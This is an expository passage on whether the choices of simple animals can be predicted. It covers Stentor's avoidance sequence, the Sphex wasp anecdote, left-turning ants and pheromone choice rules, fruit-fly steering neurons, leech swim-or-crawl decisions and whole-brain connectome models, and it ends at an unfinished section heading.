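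*Stentor roeseli* was a more serious problem for that theory. It is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to algae and sweeps food into its mouth with its cilia. Jennings repeatedly squirted an irritant at it from a pipette. At first the cell bent away. When that did not help, it reversed its cilia and, as Science News puts it, began to "spit" water out of its mouth. If Jennings persisted, it contracted, and finally it let go and swam away. The cell apparently had four responses to one stimulus, and the one it gave depended on what it had already tried.

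In 1967 two American psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce this, and biologists largely stopped believing it. They had been unable to obtain *Stentor roeseli*, so they had used a related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim and swam off as soon as the irritant arrived.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the species Jennings had studied. His carmine powder rarely had any effect, so they squirted the cells with tiny plastic beads suspended in water with a little sodium azide, a poison, and filmed the responses. Individual cells varied a good deal and few went through the whole sequence, but the responses generally came in the order Jennings had described. All 44 cells that let go had contracted beforehand, and 30 of them had also bent or changed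 the beat of their cilia. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, 40 gave the milder response first.

Dexter and colleagues compared these counts with the 22 out of 44 expected from tossing a coin. For the order of responses, that baseline is a little too low, because they counted bending and the change of cilia together, which gave the milder responses two chances to come first. If all three responses were equally common and came in random order, a milder one would come first about two-thirds of the time, or in 29 cells out of 44, which is still well below the 40 they counted.

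They also found that after each contraction, a cell was almost exactly as likely to let go as to stay attached, a pattern Jennings had not looked for. The share of cells still attached therefore halved with each contraction, to about (1/2)^*k* after *k* contractions. On this model, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to leave than a cell that has contracted once. This last step needs no memory, so any evidence that the cell keeps track of its past has to come from the earlier steps.

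The paper acknowledges a weakness in that evidence. The azide may have built up in the water with each squirt, making the later squirts a stronger stimulus than the earlier ones. A cell with a fixed response to each dose would then bend at a low dose and contract at a high one without remembering anything. In one case two cells responded differently to the same squirt, which suggests that the stimulus alone did not determine the response, though one cell may simply have received more azide. Still, the experiment shows that Jennings described the animal correctly and that the 1967 failure was a poor reason to dismiss him.

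Dexter and colleagues write that the cell "changes its mind", and they present Jennings's results as evidence of agency against Loeb's view that life is only physical chemistry. Jennings and Loeb are less opposed than this suggests. The outer membrane of *Stentor* can produce electrical pulses similar to a neuron's, and the team suspects that the membrane and the layer beneath it generate the whole sequence. If the team is right, Jennings described the cell's behaviour correctly, and Loeb was right that physical chemistry produces it.

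### The wasp that repeats itself

The best-known evidence that insect behaviour is rigid comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Newman used the wasp's forty inspections of her burrow to illustrate Descartes's argument about narrow skills.

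The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a popular 1963 book about the brain, comparing the wasp's routine to a computer's subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous in the 1980s and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. Daniel Dennett returned to it for thirty years, in particular to describe a common fear about free will, that we too are sphexish, only less obviously so.

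In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote through Wooldridge to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and collected the later attempts to repeat Fabre's test.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when someone kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Henri Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times. In another colony, wasps dragged the cricket straight in, some after two or three repeats. |
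| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She dragged the prey straight in after four repeats on two of the days and after seven on the last. |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Wasps repeated the visit up to 20 times, then stopped repeating it. |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps repeated the visit three or four times at most. |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four stopped for other reasons. |

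Fabre himself had watched wasps of the same species see through his trick, but he decided they were exceptions. As Keijzer points out, he gave no reason, but it suited his belief that God had created each species with unchanging instincts. A popular science book of 1931, from which Wooldridge seems to have taken the story, went on to describe the Peckhams' more flexible wasp in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left out both that wasp and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

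The repeated visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps go back into the burrow head first to turn round, so that they can come out facing the prey and pull it in. Brockmann thought that the visit protects the wasp against prey getting stuck in the tunnel. On sandy slopes, caterpillars also slide away from the entrance when no experimenter has moved them. One of Teschner's wasps lost hers down a steep slope six times. On the seventh attempt she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it up above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned round, and then drew it in. A reader who follows Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher faculty where a lower one would do, may attribute this to trial and error, but a wasp that learns that way is still not repeating a fixed routine.

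The story is partly true. Twelve of Brockmann's 31 wasps kept repeating the routine to the end, and when she tested 14 wasps a second time, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. Some wasps get stuck every time, but the tests refute the claim, made by several philosophers, that *Sphex* always does.

Keijzer suggests that the story survives partly because it suits opposite views about the mind. Dualists can use it to show how different insects are from us, and materialists to show that we are probably machines too. He also suspects that much of the story's effect comes from the experimenter's control over the wasp. In one psychological study, displays that normally looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start them at will. Similarly, once we can make a wasp go in and out of a hole whenever we like, she no longer seems to be doing anything herself.

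The wasp's repeated visits to the burrow are a poor guide to whether it is acting or only responding by reflex. Someone who keeps hiding a friend's glasses can make him search all afternoon, and can predict quite well where he will look, but each search is still an action. Likewise, moving the cricket does not turn the wasp's later visits into something else if the first was an action, and if the first was only a reflex, it was one before the forty repeats.

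### Same stimulus, different response

We can learn more about how such a wasp works from Baerends's other experiments on *Ammophila adriaansei* than from moving her caterpillars. She looks after several nests at once and feeds the larvae over several days. Each day's feeding begins with a visit on which she brings nothing. Baerends replaced some nests with plaster ones that he could open, and added or removed caterpillars before this visit. What the wasp found on the visit changed how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the day after, when the larva was out of sight and she was dealing with other nests. A single look had caused a lasting change in her that affected what she did when she next met a caterpillar.

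Baerends explained both the rigid and the flexible parts of the wasp's behaviour by proposing that she has internal states, or moods, arranged in a hierarchy. Each mood makes some actions available and rules out others. Pulling in the caterpillar is a mood near the bottom with few available actions, so a wasp in that mood tends to repeat herself, while moods higher up leave her more options.

The idea that each stimulus produces one fixed response is therefore too simple, even for animals that biologists chose as examples of it. The caterpillar's response to a window depends on whether it has eaten, and the wasp's response to a caterpillar depends on what she found in the nest that morning. *Stentor* is probably another exception, if the azide did not cause the behaviour observed.

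None of this counts against mechanism. A turnstile given the same push may hold or give way, depending on whether a coin has moved a catch inside it. An ant that remembers its route and a wasp with moods could be machines of the same general kind, with many more internal states. Turner denied that ants are mere reflex machines, but neither his denial nor his experiments ruled out that they are machines with memories.

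This reply is risky because it can explain any behavior. Whenever a caterpillar ignores the light, we can say it was in the wrong state. An internal state helps explain behavior only when we can identify it without waiting to see what the animal does. Loeb knew which caterpillars had eaten, and Baerends knew how many caterpillars were in the nest, so each could predict what the animal would do next.

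## Predicting a choice from rules of behaviour

An observer may know much less about an ant at a fork than Loeb and Baerends knew about their insects. She may see only which wall it is walking along, or how many ants went left before it. She can still predict its turn if she has a rule linking what she sees to what ants usually do. Biologists have looked for such rules by sending ants through forks and counting their turns.

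### Left turns in a strange nest

*Temnothorax albipennis* is a small ant that lives in dark cracks in rock, in colonies of up to a few hundred workers. If the nest is damaged, scouts look for another. In *Ants show a leftward turning bias when exploring unknown nest sites*, Hunt, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2014) tested whether scouts favour one side when they enter an unfamiliar cavity. They took the roof off a colony's nest and placed a darker, more attractive nest across the dish. After a scout had explored the new nest, they set it aside so that it wasn't tested twice. They also cleaned or replaced parts of the new nest between visits to stop scent from building up.

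In one experiment the new nest was an open chamber. Of 89 scouts, 35 turned left along the entrance wall, 19 turned right and 35 did neither. If scouts that turn were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.040). This is fair evidence of a bias to the left, but it hardly helps predict what the next ant will do. Guessing "left" would have been correct for 39 per cent of the scouts, as often as guessing "neither".

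The team also built a narrow cavity with two successive forks, so each ant had to choose twice. Ants also tend to walk with one side close to a wall, a habit called thigmotaxis or wall-following. An ant that enters along the right wall is likely to go right at the fork even if it has a slight preference for the left. The researchers therefore noted which wall, if any, each ant was following as it entered. They started after the first 27 trials and missed a few later ones, so they had this record for 80 ants.

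At the second fork, 50 of the 80 ants went left (p = 0.033), although more had come in along the right wall than the left. Wall-following could not explain the second choice of 27 ants, because they had either entered without following a wall or stopped following it at the first fork. Of these, 21 went left (p = 0.006).

Most of that last result comes from the 13 ants that had left their wall, 12 of which went left. Among the 14 that had not been following a wall, nine went left and five went right. The first fork shows no sign of the bias, since 34 of the 80 ants went left and 46 went right. The tests also treat each ant as independent, but nestmates may behave alike, so a few colonies with a strong left bias could make the result look firmer than it is. Still, the two experiments used different colonies eight years apart and gave results in the same direction, so the bias is probably real,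 though its size is uncertain.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that the left-turning bias helps the colony. An explorer that keeps to one side of a maze will return to the entrance or reach another exit, if all the walls are connected. If every scout keeps to the same side, scouts will also meet more often, which may protect them from predators and speed up the choice of a nest. The team thinks the bias is probably a reflex rather than the result of deliberation. This is a reasonable guess, but the counts do not test it, because an ant that turned left by reflex and an ant that preferred the left would be counted the same way.

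### How much the wall helps

For the 66 ants that came in along a wall, the choices at the first fork were as follows.

| Wall at entry | Went left | Went right |
|---|---|---|
| Left (29 ants) | 21 | 8 |
| Right (37 ants) | 5 | 32 |

The rule "the ant will stay on its wall" fits 21 + 32 = 53 of these 66 choices, or 80 per cent. The best guess for someone who cannot see the wall is "right" every time, which fits 8 + 32 = 40, or 61 per cent. Seeing the wall therefore adds 13 correct predictions. These scores, like the figures in the next two paragraphs, are calculated from the counts in the team's table; the team did not report them.

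We can also measure how much knowing the wall reduces our uncertainty about an ant's turn. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits. If an ant goes left with probability *p*, the uncertainty about its turn is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is 1 when the two sides are equally likely, as with a fair coin, and 0 when the turn is certain. Across all the ants, the split is 26 to 40 and the uncertainty is about 0.97 bits. It is 0.85 bits for ants on the left wall and 0.57 for ants on the right wall, which gives an average of 0.69 when weighted by the number of ants on each wall. Knowing the wall therefore removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty, even though the rule is right four times in five.

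The 80 per cent score comes from the same data that suggested using the rule, so the rule still needs a test on new colonies. The score would probably not fall far, since biologists already knew that ants follow walls and the rule has no adjustable numbers to fit to these ants. Predicting the turn at the next fork, about a centimetre further on, is a harder test. Of the 53 ants that stayed on their wall at the first fork, 31 stayed on it at the second. Guessing "left" for all 53 would have been right 29 times, so the rule loses nearly all its advantage there. It predicts both turns correctly for only 31 of the 66 ants.

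### Do uneven eyes explain the bias?

Such a rule does not explain why ants lean left. In *Asymmetric ommatidia count and behavioural lateralization in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, Hunt, Dornan and colleagues (2018) looked for a cause in the eyes. An ant's eye has many small units called ommatidia, each with its own lens, and more units can give a finer picture. They supposed that an ant might keep its worse eye towards the wall and its better eye towards the open space. An ant with a slightly better right eye would then tend to turn left.

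Researchers took seven ants that had gone left at the second fork of the branching cavity and seven that had gone right from each of four colonies. They counted the ommatidia, or eye units, of all 56 ants under an electron microscope. Each eye had about 78 on average. Twenty-five ants had more in the right eye, 20 had more in the left, and 11 had equal numbers. The differences were small, often only a few units.

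Ants that had turned left tended to have more units in the right eye, and the reverse held for ants that had turned right. But across all 56 ants, the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.123). It became significant (p = 0.036) when the researchers excluded one ant because its eyes were unusually lopsided. That ant had turned left despite having 78 units in its left eye and 71 in its right. Any effect should show most clearly in an ant with very lopsided eyes, so it seems wrong to put much weight on the analysis without it. Two colonies showed the expected pattern fairly clearly, a third showed it weakly, and the fourth showed a weak pattern in the opposite direction.

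Hunt and colleagues call the link tentative. They tested each ant only once, and an ant that usually turns left will sometimes turn right and end up in the wrong group. This makes a real link harder to detect, so the study does not rule out an effect of the eyes. It also cannot confirm the bias itself, because the researchers picked equal numbers of left-turners and right-turners.

### Following the ants that went before

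In these experiments the researchers took care that no ant could follow another's scent. On a real trail, the ant at a fork usually has scent to go by, and its turn depends on what earlier ants did. The standard rule for this case comes from Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*. Suppose that *L* ants have already taken the left branch and *R* ants the right, each leaving the same amount of pheromone. The chance that the next ant goes left is then

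P(left) = (*k* + *L*)^*n* / ((*k* + *L*)^*n* + (*k* + *R*)^*n*)

Biologists call this a choice function. The constant *k* stands for how attractive a branch is before any ant has marked it. If *k* is large, the first few ants have little effect. The exponent *n* controls how strongly ants respond to a difference between the branches. Deneubourg's group used *k* = 20 and *n* = 2. If ten ants have gone left and none right, the next ant's chance of going left is 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900/1300, or 69 per cent. If it goes left, the ant after it is slightly more likely to go left too, and so on. A small early lead can therefore grow until nearly all the traffic uses one branch.

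The exponent *n* determines how this process ends. In the model, if *n* is greater than 1, the ants eventually all take the same branch. If *n* is less than 1, the traffic eventually splits evenly between the two branches. If *n* is exactly 1, the share of ants going left settles at a value that differs from one run to the next.

Deneubourg's group chose their constants by fitting a curve to the behaviour of colonies. Le Goff and Soulier (2017), in *Parameter Estimation of a Two-Colored Urn Model Class*, estimated them statistically from a new experiment. In each of 50 trials, they let Argentine ants into a fork one at a time, removing each ant as soon as it stepped into a branch, until 100 had chosen. The ants seemed to settle on one branch in fewer than ten trials. The best estimates were *k* = 3.26 and *n* = 1.07. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *n* ran from 0.80 to 1.99, which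 was too wide to show whether the ants would eventually have chosen one branch or spread out evenly.

The two pairs of constants look very different, but they give fairly similar predictions once many ants have passed. The following figures come from putting each pair into the formula.

| Earlier ants (left, right) | Chance of left, *k* = 20, *n* = 2 | Chance of left, *k* = 3.26, *n* = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
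| 1, 0 | 52% | 57% |
| 10, 0 | 69% | 82% |
| 60, 40 | 64% | 60% |
| 90, 10 | 93% | 89% |

A biologist with only the last two rows would need many ants to tell which pair was right. Le Goff and Soulier also consider it unrealistic that the model treats all ants as identical.

Even a colony's overall traffic can be hard to predict when ants follow one another. *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behaviour of ants* (von Thienen, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which Argentine ants walked to food over a bridge with two branches. When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 per cent of the ants took the short one in 13 of 14 experiments. When the branches were equally long, more than 80 per cent took the same branch in 23 of 26 experiments, favouring one branch in ten of these and the other in 13. In the experiments with equal branches, someone who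 knew the choice function could have predicted that most colonies would settle on a branch, but not which one.

The choice function may not describe what a single ant does, either. Von Thienen objects that researchers fitted its constants to colonies without measuring them on individual ants. He reports that the original model no longer explained the bridge experiments when he used values measured on ants. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) looked directly at individual turns in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*. They filmed ants exploring an empty arena a metre across and recorded about 600,000 short stretches of walking. They could not measure the pheromone, so they estimated it by counting how many ants had already walked over each spot.

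An ant's average turn was proportional to (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *R*), where *L* and *R* are now the estimated amounts of pheromone just ahead of it on each side. This is a form of Weber's law, in which the response to a difference depends on its size relative to the total, so doubling the pheromone on both sides leaves the average turn unchanged. When all the pheromone was on one side, the ants turned towards it by about 35 degrees on average, but individual turns typically differed from that average by about 35 degrees. If these deviations follow a bell curve, about one ant in six would turn away from the pheromone, and nearly one in three would turn right when there was three times as much pheromone on the left.

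Perna and colleagues show that this proportional but noisy response can produce much the same behaviour at a fork as the choice function with *n* = 2. An ant that steers slightly left usually ends up left of the point where the path divides, but random deviations carry some ants to the other side. As the scent on the left gets stronger, the share of ants that go left rises steeply at first and then levels off. In the team's simulation of a bridge, about 70 per cent of the ants came to use one branch. Two quite different rules for individual ants can therefore fit the same counts at a fork, so a good fit is weak evidence that ants follow either rule.

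### Simon's ant on the beach

The shape of a fork affects which branch an ant takes, as does the scent. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* reports the choices of *Lasius niger*, a common garden ant, at forks with pheromone on both branches. When the branches left the stem at equal angles, 47 per cent of the ants went right. When one branch went straight on and the other went off at a right angle, 73 per cent took the straight one. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* reports that at an asymmetrical fork with no trail to follow, 66 per cent of ants and 74 per cent of robots took the straighter branch. The difference between ants and robots could be due to chance.

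In his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon imagined an ant wandering across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but in a passage quoted in The Conversation, he argues that the path's complexity is "really a complexity in the surface of the beach", not in the ant. An ant that always keeps a wall on its left will walk straight down a smooth corridor and make thirty turns in a crack with thirty corners. Someone who saw only the second path might think the ant was following a complicated plan.

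Simon's point has held up well in some artificial settings. *Path efficiency of ant foraging trails in an artificial network* (2005) describes a computer model with rules based on the choices that ants made at tunnel forks. Using only these simple rules, simulated ants could find the shortest paths through a network. Their choices agreed well with those of real colonies, though the agreement was better for ants returning to the nest than for ants leaving it.

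But an irregular path does not prove that the ground was irregular, since Argentine ants also wander in empty arenas. *The expandable network of ant exploration* (Gordon, 1995) reports that their paths were more convoluted when many ants were exploring together and straighter when there were few. Simon could fairly reply that the other ants and the pheromone they leave are part of the surroundings too. But then the surroundings include everything that earlier ants happened to do, which a map of the beach would not show.

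The ant itself also contributes more to its path than Simon supposed. Researchers who study ant navigation quote him in The Conversation and describe several separate abilities. An ant tracks the distance and direction it has travelled so that it can head straight home. It learns the views along familiar routes, and it searches systematically when lost. It can also turn back the way it came when it suddenly finds itself somewhere strange, but only if it has just seen the surroundings of its nest. Two ants on the same patch of sand may therefore set off in opposite directions because of what each saw a minute earlier. Each of these abilities may still be fairly simple, but predicting the ant's path requires knowing its recent history as well as the beach.

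Even in a well-mapped place, a good rule soon fails to predict a single ant's path. If a rule is right 80 per cent of the time at each fork, and its mistakes at different forks are unrelated, it predicts five forks in a row correctly only about a third of the time. For ten forks, the figure is about 11 per cent. The overall pattern of traffic may be much easier to predict, because mistakes in one direction can cancel mistakes in the other.

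### A hundred ants and one ant

Suppose that 62.5 per cent of scouts go left at the second fork, as 50 of the 80 did, and that none can smell where the others went. There is then about a 95 per cent chance that between 53 and 72 of the next hundred will go left. This is a useful prediction about the group, but the best guess for each ant is "left", and that guess will be wrong for 37 or 38 of the hundred on average.

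Testing more ants would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't much improve the guess about the next ant. To improve that guess, a researcher needs to know something that differs from one ant to the next, such as which wall the ant is following. Recordings from the ant's nervous system might reveal other differences.

An ant's past turns might also help predict its next one, depending on whether individual ants differ in how often they go left. If every scout goes left five times in eight, seeing one of an ant's turns would not help predict its next. If five-eighths of the scouts always go left and the others always go right, seeing one turn would be enough to predict all the ant's later turns. The truth may well be somewhere in between, since individual fruit flies differ in which way they tend to turn. The counts from *Temnothorax* fit all of these possibilities, because each ant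 came to the second fork only once. Hunt and colleagues propose marking individual ants and testing each at least ten times over several days, which would begin to show which possibility is right.

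## Predicting a choice from the nervous system

A rule such as "the ant will stay on its wall" gives the same prediction for every ant on that wall. To predict how individual ants will differ, a researcher could look at their neural activity just before they turn. Among animals with legs, biologists have made the most progress with this approach in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They have mapped most of the connections between its neurons, and many of those neurons are so similar across flies that a researcher can find the same one in each animal and record from it while the fly walks.

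A fly's brain has about 130,000 neurons. Its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, has about 22,000 more, including those that drive the leg and wing muscles. Simpson (2023), in *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, reports that only about 1,300 neurons, called descending neurons, carry signals from the brain through the neck to the nerve cord. A headless fly can still stand up after being knocked over and groom itself when its bristles are bent, but it takes only a few steps, and only if prodded. The nerve cord can therefore coordinate the legs to some extent without the brain. But to predict where a fly will walk, a researcher needs to know what signals the brain is sending to the nerve cord.

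### How a fly turns towards a goal

Imagine a fly that has been walking north and has drifted to the left. Its nervous system corrects the drift roughly as follows:

1. A ring of neurons in the middle of the brain works as a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and the patch moves round the ring as the fly turns.
2. Neurons called PFL3 cells compare this heading with a goal heading, the direction in which the fly has been trying to go.
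3. Because the fly is pointing to the left of its goal, the PFL3 cells excite a descending neuron called DNa02 on the right side of the brain. Through other neurons, they also inhibit the matching DNa02 on the left.
4. Each DNa02 runs down its own side of the nerve cord to the networks that move the three legs on that side.
5. The fly turns towards the side where DNa02 is more active, which is the right. As it turns, the active patch moves round the ring until the heading matches the goal.

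In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) worked out much of step 3 from connectomes rather than by recording from the PFL3 cells. They call the arrangement a see-saw because when one DNa02 neuron is excited, the other is inhibited.

To test whether the compass steers the fly, the researchers manipulated neurons that pass information about the fly's turning to the compass. They made these neurons sensitive to a chemical, ATP, and puffed a little of it onto them. The active patch jumped to another part of the ring, as if the fly had turned. If a fly is facing north and its compass suddenly registers west, the five steps predict that it will turn right until the compass registers north again. By then its body will be facing east.

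The flies typically turned in the direction that would restore the compass, and in 40 per cent of trials the patch returned fully to its original position. The direction of the turns is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared directions in 53 trials in which the patch had come back. Since the patch moves when the fly turns, a fly in those trials was likely to have turned the right way. The patch also drifts by itself, so it would sometimes have come back by chance. Still, the flies usually turned the shorter way round, left after a jump in one direction and right after a jump in the other, which would be odd if the compass did not steer them.

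This is a modest case of goal-directed behaviour, since the fly makes different turns to reach the same heading. It also shows how memory could steer an insect, which Loeb did not explain in his account of the homing wasp. One set of neurons in the fly compares a stored direction with the direction the fly is facing, so the stored direction can guide the legs.

### How well one pair of neurons predicts the turn

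To record from DNa02, Rayshubskiy and colleagues glued each fly to a thin steel plate, opened its head and let it walk on a small ball floating on air. Sensors tracked the ball's rotation to measure how fast the fly was trying to turn. A fly has one DNa02 on each side of the brain, and the researchers recorded from both at once in four flies.

In all four, average turning speed rose in a nearly straight line with the difference between the two firing rates. If *f*_R and *f*_L are the firing rates on the right and left, and *v* is the speed of rotation to the right, then on average

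*v*(*t* + 150 ms) ≈ *m* (*f*_R(*t*) − *f*_L(*t*))

where *m* is a constant for each fly. So if a difference of ten pulses a second went with a turn of 50 degrees a second in some fly, a difference of 20 would go with about 100. The researchers compared firing with movement 150 milliseconds later because that was the average delay between them. Some of the delay may come from the ball, which takes time to get moving.

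Like the rule for how ants turn towards scent, the straight line describes only averages. To predict the turning from moment to moment, the researchers calculated a filter for each neuron. This is a curve, *h*, that gives the average change in turning at each delay after a brief burst of firing. The predicted speed is then a sum over the recent past:

*v*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*s*) *f*(*t* − *s*)

Here *s* is the time since the neuron fired, so a burst 150 milliseconds ago has a large weight and one several seconds ago has almost none. The sum of the predictions from the left and right neurons matched turns in both directions well. Recording from only one of the pair was less useful, because a neuron that is already silent can't fire any less when the fly turns more sharply the other way.

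The team also measured how much of the variation between turns DNa02 accounts for when a fly gets the same treatment each time. In one fly whose compass they had shifted, DNa02's firing accounted for about half the variation in the speed of the correcting turns (*R*² = 0.51). In other flies, they used light to switch on the smell neurons of one antenna, and the flies turned towards the imaginary smell. DNa02's firing accounted for 16 to 40 per cent of the variation in those turns, depending on the fly. These figures are slightly high because the researchers fitted each line to the same trials they used to score it. But flies that had not had their heads opened turned more strongly and consistently, so the surgery may have added some of the unexplained variation.

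Experiments with simulated heat show that DNa02's activity is linked to the coming movement rather than to the stimulus. When the researchers switched on heat-sensing neurons in one antenna, the flies turned away, and DNa02 fired more on the side opposite the heat. With the smell, it had fired more on the same side. In both cases, DNa02 fired more on the side to which the fly was about to turn. An observer could therefore predict the direction of the turn from the two DNa02 neurons alone, without knowing whether the fly had sensed a smell or heat.

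But she would need to know whether the fly was walking. When the flies stood still, DNa02 fired less overall, but a smell on one side changed its firing by about as much as during walking. Their legs didn't visibly move, so someone who looked only at the change in firing would have wrongly predicted a turn. Rayshubskiy and colleagues suggest that the neuron carries a "latent" drive to steer even when the fly is not walking, though they cannot rule out tiny changes of posture.

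### From the command to the legs

An animal with six legs can turn left by taking longer strides on the right, shorter strides on the left, or both. Yang, Brezovec and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, found that flies do both, and that different descending neurons are responsible for each. DNa02 shortens the strides on the inside of the turn. Another neuron, DNg13, crosses to the other side of the body on its way down and lengthens the strides on the outside. The changes are only about 5 per cent of the fly's body length, but they add up quickly because a fly takes about ten steps a second.

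DNa02 tends to fire more when the fly slows down as it turns, which makes a sharp kink in its path, while DNg13 tends to fire more when the fly speeds up and turns in a curve. A researcher who recorded both neurons could therefore predict something about the shape of the path as well as its direction.

Yang and colleagues had started with 16 types of descending neuron and found five in which the difference in activity between left and right correlated with turning. In each, the activity changed before the fly turned. Neurons that cause turns would be expected to do this, but so could neurons that merely receive a copy of the signal. They note that correlation is not strong evidence of causation here, because many of a fly's leg movements occur together. The two neurons they stimulated directly were also active during some leg changes that the stimulation did not produce.

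Researchers can check this by switching a neuron on or off and watching the fly. When Yang and colleagues gave one DNa02 neuron a 200-millisecond pulse of light, the fly turned towards that side and the legs on that side took shorter strides. Rayshubskiy and colleagues also made flies turn towards the side of the DNa02 they stimulated, though the average effect was small. Switching the neurons off had less effect. Flies with both DNa02 neurons silenced rotated as fast as before. When Yang and colleagues silenced just one, the legs on that side took longer strides, but any turn away from that side was too small to be statistically significant. However, in a later study that Rayshubskiy and colleagues describe, flies whose DNa02 neurons had been destroyed made clearly slower turns after a shift in the compass.

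DNa02 therefore helps to cause turns, but it predicts them better than its own contribution would suggest. The likely reason is that many other steering neurons are active at the same time, so its activity can be a good guide to when the fly will turn even if the fly could make most of the turn without it. A researcher who had only recorded from DNa02 would probably have overestimated its effect.

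A neuron's effect can also depend on what the animal is already doing. Simpson describes experiments in which the same descending neurons set off different behaviours depending on what the fly had been doing just before. Similarly, a fly stretches out its legs when a dark shape grows quickly in its view. This launches the fly if it is standing and prepares it to land if it is in the air. A list of each neuron's effects would therefore give wrong predictions unless it included the circumstances in which each effect occurs.

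### Swimming or crawling

A turn can be slight or sharp, but some choices are between two different movements. A leech touched near its tail usually either swims or crawls away. It tends to swim in deep water and crawl in shallow water, so an observer who knows the depth can make a fair guess about which it will do without knowing anything about neurons.

In 2005 Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan studied how a leech chooses between swimming and crawling by taking out its nerve cord and keeping it alive in a dish. *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron* explains why this works. The cord has 21 nearly identical clusters of about 400 neurons each, and even with no body attached, it can produce the rhythms of neural activity that would make a leech swim or crawl. Biologists call this fictive swimming and crawling.

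The researchers stained the cord with dyes that change with a neuron's voltage, so they could watch nearly all the neurons on one face of a cluster at once. They then stimulated a nerve so that the cord produced swimming about half the time and crawling the other half. According to *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches*, a small group of neurons whose activity rose and fell together differed between the two outcomes before either rhythm began. On average, this difference appeared 290 milliseconds earlier than in the individual neurons that later differed between the outcomes.

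The 290-millisecond lead is over other neurons rather than over a movement. It marks when the recordings for swimming and crawling started to differ, but does not measure how often someone who saw only the early activity would have guessed right. Still, the experiment is close to the case of an ant that could go either way at a fork, because much the same stimulus led to two different results and the neurons' activity began to diverge before the rhythm itself did.

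The team then intervened on cell 208, one of the neurons that distinguished swimming from crawling early. Raising its voltage made the cord more likely to crawl, and lowering it made the cord more likely to swim. So cell 208 influences the choice without fully determining it. Another neuron, cell 204, distinguished the two behaviors only later. The review concludes that cell 204 carries out a decision the earlier group has already made.

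### Simulating a whole brain

Recording from two neurons leaves out what all the others are doing. Another approach is to build a computer model of the whole brain from its connectome, stimulate the model's sensory inputs and observe its response. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes such a model of the fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

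Each neuron in the model is very simple. It has a voltage *V* that drifts back to a resting level when nothing happens and moves when signals arrive:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*_rest) + input

The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and resets, and the pulse changes the voltage of every neuron that the firing neuron connects to. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the model calculates each change by multiplying the number of connections between the two neurons by a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. The change is negative if the firing neuron is inhibitory. All the neurons have the same threshold and the same τ. Real neurons differ in all these respects, and a connectome doesn't record the differences.

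The model is crude, but it did surprisingly well. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that became active included ones that respond to taste in living flies and that flies need to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the brain's feeding region would activate a motor neuron, which is a neuron that drives a muscle. The researchers tested this by using light to switch on those neurons in real flies. The model made good predictions about grooming too, identifying the small circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

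These predictions were about which neurons take part in a behaviour in flies generally. No one used the model to predict whether a particular fly would stick out its mouthparts in the next second. Scoring such a model also requires care, because most of the brain's neurons presumably have little to do with feeding, so someone testing neurons at random could be right most of the time by always predicting "no effect".

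In October 2025, HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* announced a map of all the neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Google Research, which worked on the map, counts over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Earlier maps of the brain and the cord came from different animals, so researchers had to match the cut ends of the descending neurons by their shape. With the new map, they can trace an unbroken path from the antenna through DNa02 to the neurons that move a leg.

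That path is only part of what moves the leg. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, based on another joint map, reports that sense organs in each body part are the main influence on the neurons that drive it. A leg's movement depends heavily on what the leg senses, and long-distance neurons such as DNa02 adjust it. Predicting that movement would therefore require knowing about the ground under the fly's feet as well as the signals coming down from the brain.

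### Giving the model a body

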